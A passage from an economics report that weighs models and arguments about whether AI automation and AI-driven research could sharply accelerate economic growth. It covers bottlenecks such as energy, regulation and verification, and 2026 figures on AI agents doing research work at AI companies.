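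They then calculated what would have happened if machines had kept improving at the same pace but taken over no new tasks after 1950. Machines would have become extremely good at the third of tasks they already did, and the other two thirds would have held back output. TFP growth would have been 1.0 percentage point a year lower, or 87% of the total.

This result depends on estimates from ChatGPT. Jones and Tonetti asked it to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far each had been automated in each decade. It estimated that the automated share rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. If automation actually proceeded at half that speed, machines improved only 0.1 points a year faster than workers, and the main finding largely disappears. The result also depends on the elasticity. At an elasticity of 0.1, the lost growth is 57% of the total. At 0.5, it is 134%, which means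 TFP would have fallen.

The estimates don't suggest that slower automation caused the 1973 slowdown. Jones and Tonetti's figures imply that machines took over about 1.6% of the remaining human tasks each year between 1950 and 1975, 1.9% between 1975 and 2000, and 1.7% after that. In their framework, slower growth must therefore have had another cause, such as slower improvement in the machines themselves.

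### Two simulations of the future

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti added research to the model. New ideas make machines better, so firms automate more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. They set β at 3 and assume the population grows 1% a year.

If machines keep improving at their past pace, growth in output per head rises only from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075. Income in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed at 2%. For the next 75 years it makes almost no difference whether machines eventually take over every task or can never do the last 3%.

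In the other simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they did in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than workers do. Growth starts at 4.2% a year, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The American economy has not followed this path so far. Output per hour grew by only 2.1% a year between the end of 2019 and the middle of 2026.

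The slow simulation is less reassuring about the long run than its figure for 2075 suggests. Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of the feedback in a single number, Φ. If Φ is above 1, growth explodes. If it is below 1, growth in output per head eventually settles at

Φ × population growth ÷ (1 − Φ)

Φ is 0.95 if past patterns continue and 2.06 if the economy behaves like the computer industry. With a Φ of 0.95 and population growth of 1%, the economy grows by 19% a year, but only after a very long time. A Φ of 0.90 would give 9%, so a small error in measuring Φ greatly changes the long-run growth forecast.

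As long as Φ is below 1, long-run growth is zero if the population stops growing. The simulations assume the population never stops growing, although demographers expect the world's population to start shrinking late this century. If AI merely continued past automation, long-run growth would therefore still depend on population growth.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that the model has a single stock of ideas that improves machines at every task, when firms would have strong reasons to direct research at whichever tasks were holding back output. Coey adds that the model cannot represent AI that improves itself, because it does not separate ideas about AI from other ideas. Coey also doubts that λ and β will keep their past values, since AI may help scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments.

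Self-improvement is probably the most serious of these omissions, because β is so low for chips. Directed research is a weaker objection, because education and health care have been getting more expensive for decades without attracting enough invention to make their productivity grow quickly. That record may be a poor guide, though, because past inventors could not run experiments on AI teachers. Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model. This would change less than it seems, because the model already allows machines to do any task that a person does. The outcome depends on how soon machines become good enough to replace people in the last few tasks.

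### Benjamin Jones and Davidson on bottlenecks

Benjamin Jones, one of the three economists behind the 2019 model, reviewed Davidson's work in detail and thought growth of 30% a year very unlikely. His main reason was that an economy's growth comes to depend on whatever the economy does badly. In 2018, for example, an Illinois farmer harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one combine harvester. But farming has shrunk from about half of American output to a couple of percent, so even extraordinary progress there now adds little to growth.

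More machines may not help at all with some tasks. Self-driving cars replace drivers, but adding more of them doesn't get anyone across town faster, and may make traffic worse. Faster travel would need a new kind of vehicle. AI might invent one, but Benjamin Jones expects bottlenecks in research too. If an AI system needed a larger particle collider to test a theory, building it would take years.

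Davidson replied that output could rise a great deal before such bottlenecks limited it. Copies of AI systems as capable as the best human experts could give everyone medical advice, teaching and legal help. They could also guide less skilled workers through practical jobs and eventually control robots. If people had all the services they wanted, the systems could work on other things people valued, such as longer lives.

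Benjamin Jones calculated that income per head would rise by only 50% if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, while Davidson calculated that it would quadruple. The formula above gives Davidson's answer if e is two thirds, the value Davidson used, and Benjamin Jones's answer if e is about 0.37. With Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3, the gain would be 35%. Spread over ten years, a 35% gain would add about 3 percentage points a year to growth, and a quadrupling about 15. Even the 35% gain would roughly double world growth for a decade, although it would require AI to reach a level of productivity that no technology has approached.

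Davidson had also argued that growth had already risen tenfold, from 0.3% to 3% a year, and might do so again, to 30%. Benjamin Jones objected that the ratio depends on a very uncertain estimate of ancient growth, and that the record shows a rise of only about 3 percentage points, while reaching 30% would take a rise of nearly 30. Davidson accepted that this weakened his argument, but replied that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to rule out growth of 3%. This is a good reply to the claim that 30% growth is impossible, but it does little to show that such growth is likely.

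### Energy, regulation and catch-up

If scarce energy slowed growth, extra researchers would help only by finding ways to produce more of it or use less. Energy would not stop growth from accelerating while it made up only 4% of costs, because with a β of 3, growth can accelerate as long as fixed inputs take less than a third of output. But energy's share would rise if supply could not keep up. Between 1973 and 1981, when Americans were cutting fuel use unusually fast, output per unit of fossil fuel grew by 3.7% a year. At that pace, an economy growing by 30% a year would still need 25% more energy every year. AI could design power stations quickly, but someone would still have to build them and connect them to the grid.

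Erdil and Besiroglu accept that energy, land and capital could be bottlenecks, but complain that people who appeal to such limits rarely calculate how much acceleration the limits would still allow. The complaint is fair, because an energy shortage that kept growth below 30% might easily allow 6%.

A fixed regulatory delay would only postpone the gains from AI research. If a new medicine takes two years to design and eight to test and approve, designing it instantly shortens the process by a fifth. But AI could design many medicines at once, so the number reaching patients could still rise sharply after eight years. A fixed number of inspectors or trial places would instead limit how many medicines could be approved, however many AI designed.

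Rules could also restrict AI itself. Benjamin Jones expects doctors, lawyers and public employees to resist being replaced. Davidson answered that AI might do most of the work while a qualified person signed off on it, and that if one region allowed full automation and grew very fast, others would follow. Erdil and Besiroglu similarly think that regulation could prevent very fast growth only with lasting worldwide coordination.

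*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in August the company limited where its staff could run its most capable type of model. The computing power used to train that type fell by 59% in a week, but total use hardly changed because researchers moved work to other models. One week at one company is slight evidence, but it suggests that narrow rules may redirect AI research without slowing it much.

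If growth slowed because catch-up ended, AI researchers would help by advancing the technological frontier, which would give other countries more to copy, but they wouldn't directly address the reasons poor countries adopt technology slowly. Benjamin Jones pointed to corruption, conflict and weak property rights, and had seen no argument for how AI would solve such problems. Davidson answered that differences in skills also explain part of the gap between rich and poor countries, and that AI could supply the missing expertise.

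If AI raised the speed of catch-up from its recent 0.4% a year to the benchmark of 2%, world growth would rise by about 1.8 percentage points, according to this report's own calculation using the regional income gaps of 2001. Growth would go from about 3% to nearly 5%, the rate of the 1960s, without faster progress at the frontier. The boost would fade as the gaps closed, as it did in Western Europe and Japan.

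### What AI was doing in research by late 2026

AI companies are the best place to look for the new feedback loop, because they use their own systems to develop better ones. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff were running 3.1 eight-hour days of AI agent work for every day a person worked. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the company estimated that agents completed 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers also changed which tasks they assigned, so some of the improvement may come from better task selection.

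Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded in 79% of checks on training runs but failed in 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. High-level planning made up very little of what OpenAI's agents produced between January and August. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main limits on progress, which is Baumol's argument applied to research. It also expects computing power to matter more as other limits ease.

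It is harder to tell how much faster research has become. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, notes that tests of AI research ability often use simplified problems, and that it is very difficult to run an accurate experiment comparing researchers with and without AI. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate on clearly defined tasks, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. The Rundown AI reports that METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. Anthropic had withheld much of the most informative evidence from publication.

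Anthropic's own figures allow a rough comparison with the weak-links theory. Its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. If AI did a share s of the work at no cost and researchers moved to the remaining tasks, research would speed up by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(1/(1 − e)), where e is the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

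| Share of work done by AI | Speed-up if e is 0.3 | Speed-up if e is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| 90% | 27 | 100 |

These calculations are original and leave out computing power, which would limit research long before it became 100 times faster. Both results for 26% lie within the range estimated for Anthropic, so the observed speed-up is compatible with strong weak-link effects. A modest effect now is poor evidence of a modest effect later, because most of the gain in the table comes when AI takes over the last tasks.

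Checking may be one of those last tasks. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) notes that AI can produce a derivation or data analysis in moments, but checking it may require reading the original sources, reproducing the result or running an experiment. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) argues that verification may be replacing programming as the slowest part of a project, and Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes validation as the new bottleneck in science. The Rundown AI reported that when OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results in October, it withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

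Mathematics suits AI well because computers can check formal proofs. A new drug or building material needs physical tests, and a faster AI cannot shorten a five-year trial. Software and mathematics could therefore advance faster for some time before the gains appeared in TFP.

### The explanations compared

| Explanation | Effect of AI researchers | What else must change for growth to accelerate |
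|---|---|---|
| Demographic transition | Output can buy researchers again | Machines must also do most production work, or β must be below about 1 |
| Ideas are harder to find | A burst of growth that fades | The number of AI researchers must keep rising fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty |
| Shift to slow-growing services | Modest gains while some essential tasks still need people | Machines must take over care, teaching, construction and the checking of research |
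| Energy | Better ways to produce and save energy | Companies must build power stations and grids almost as fast as output grows |
| Regulation | More inventions waiting for approval | Governments must approve more products and allow AI to do regulated work |
| End of catch-up | More new technology for other countries to copy | Research must accelerate at the frontier, because faster adoption alone gives only a temporary boost |
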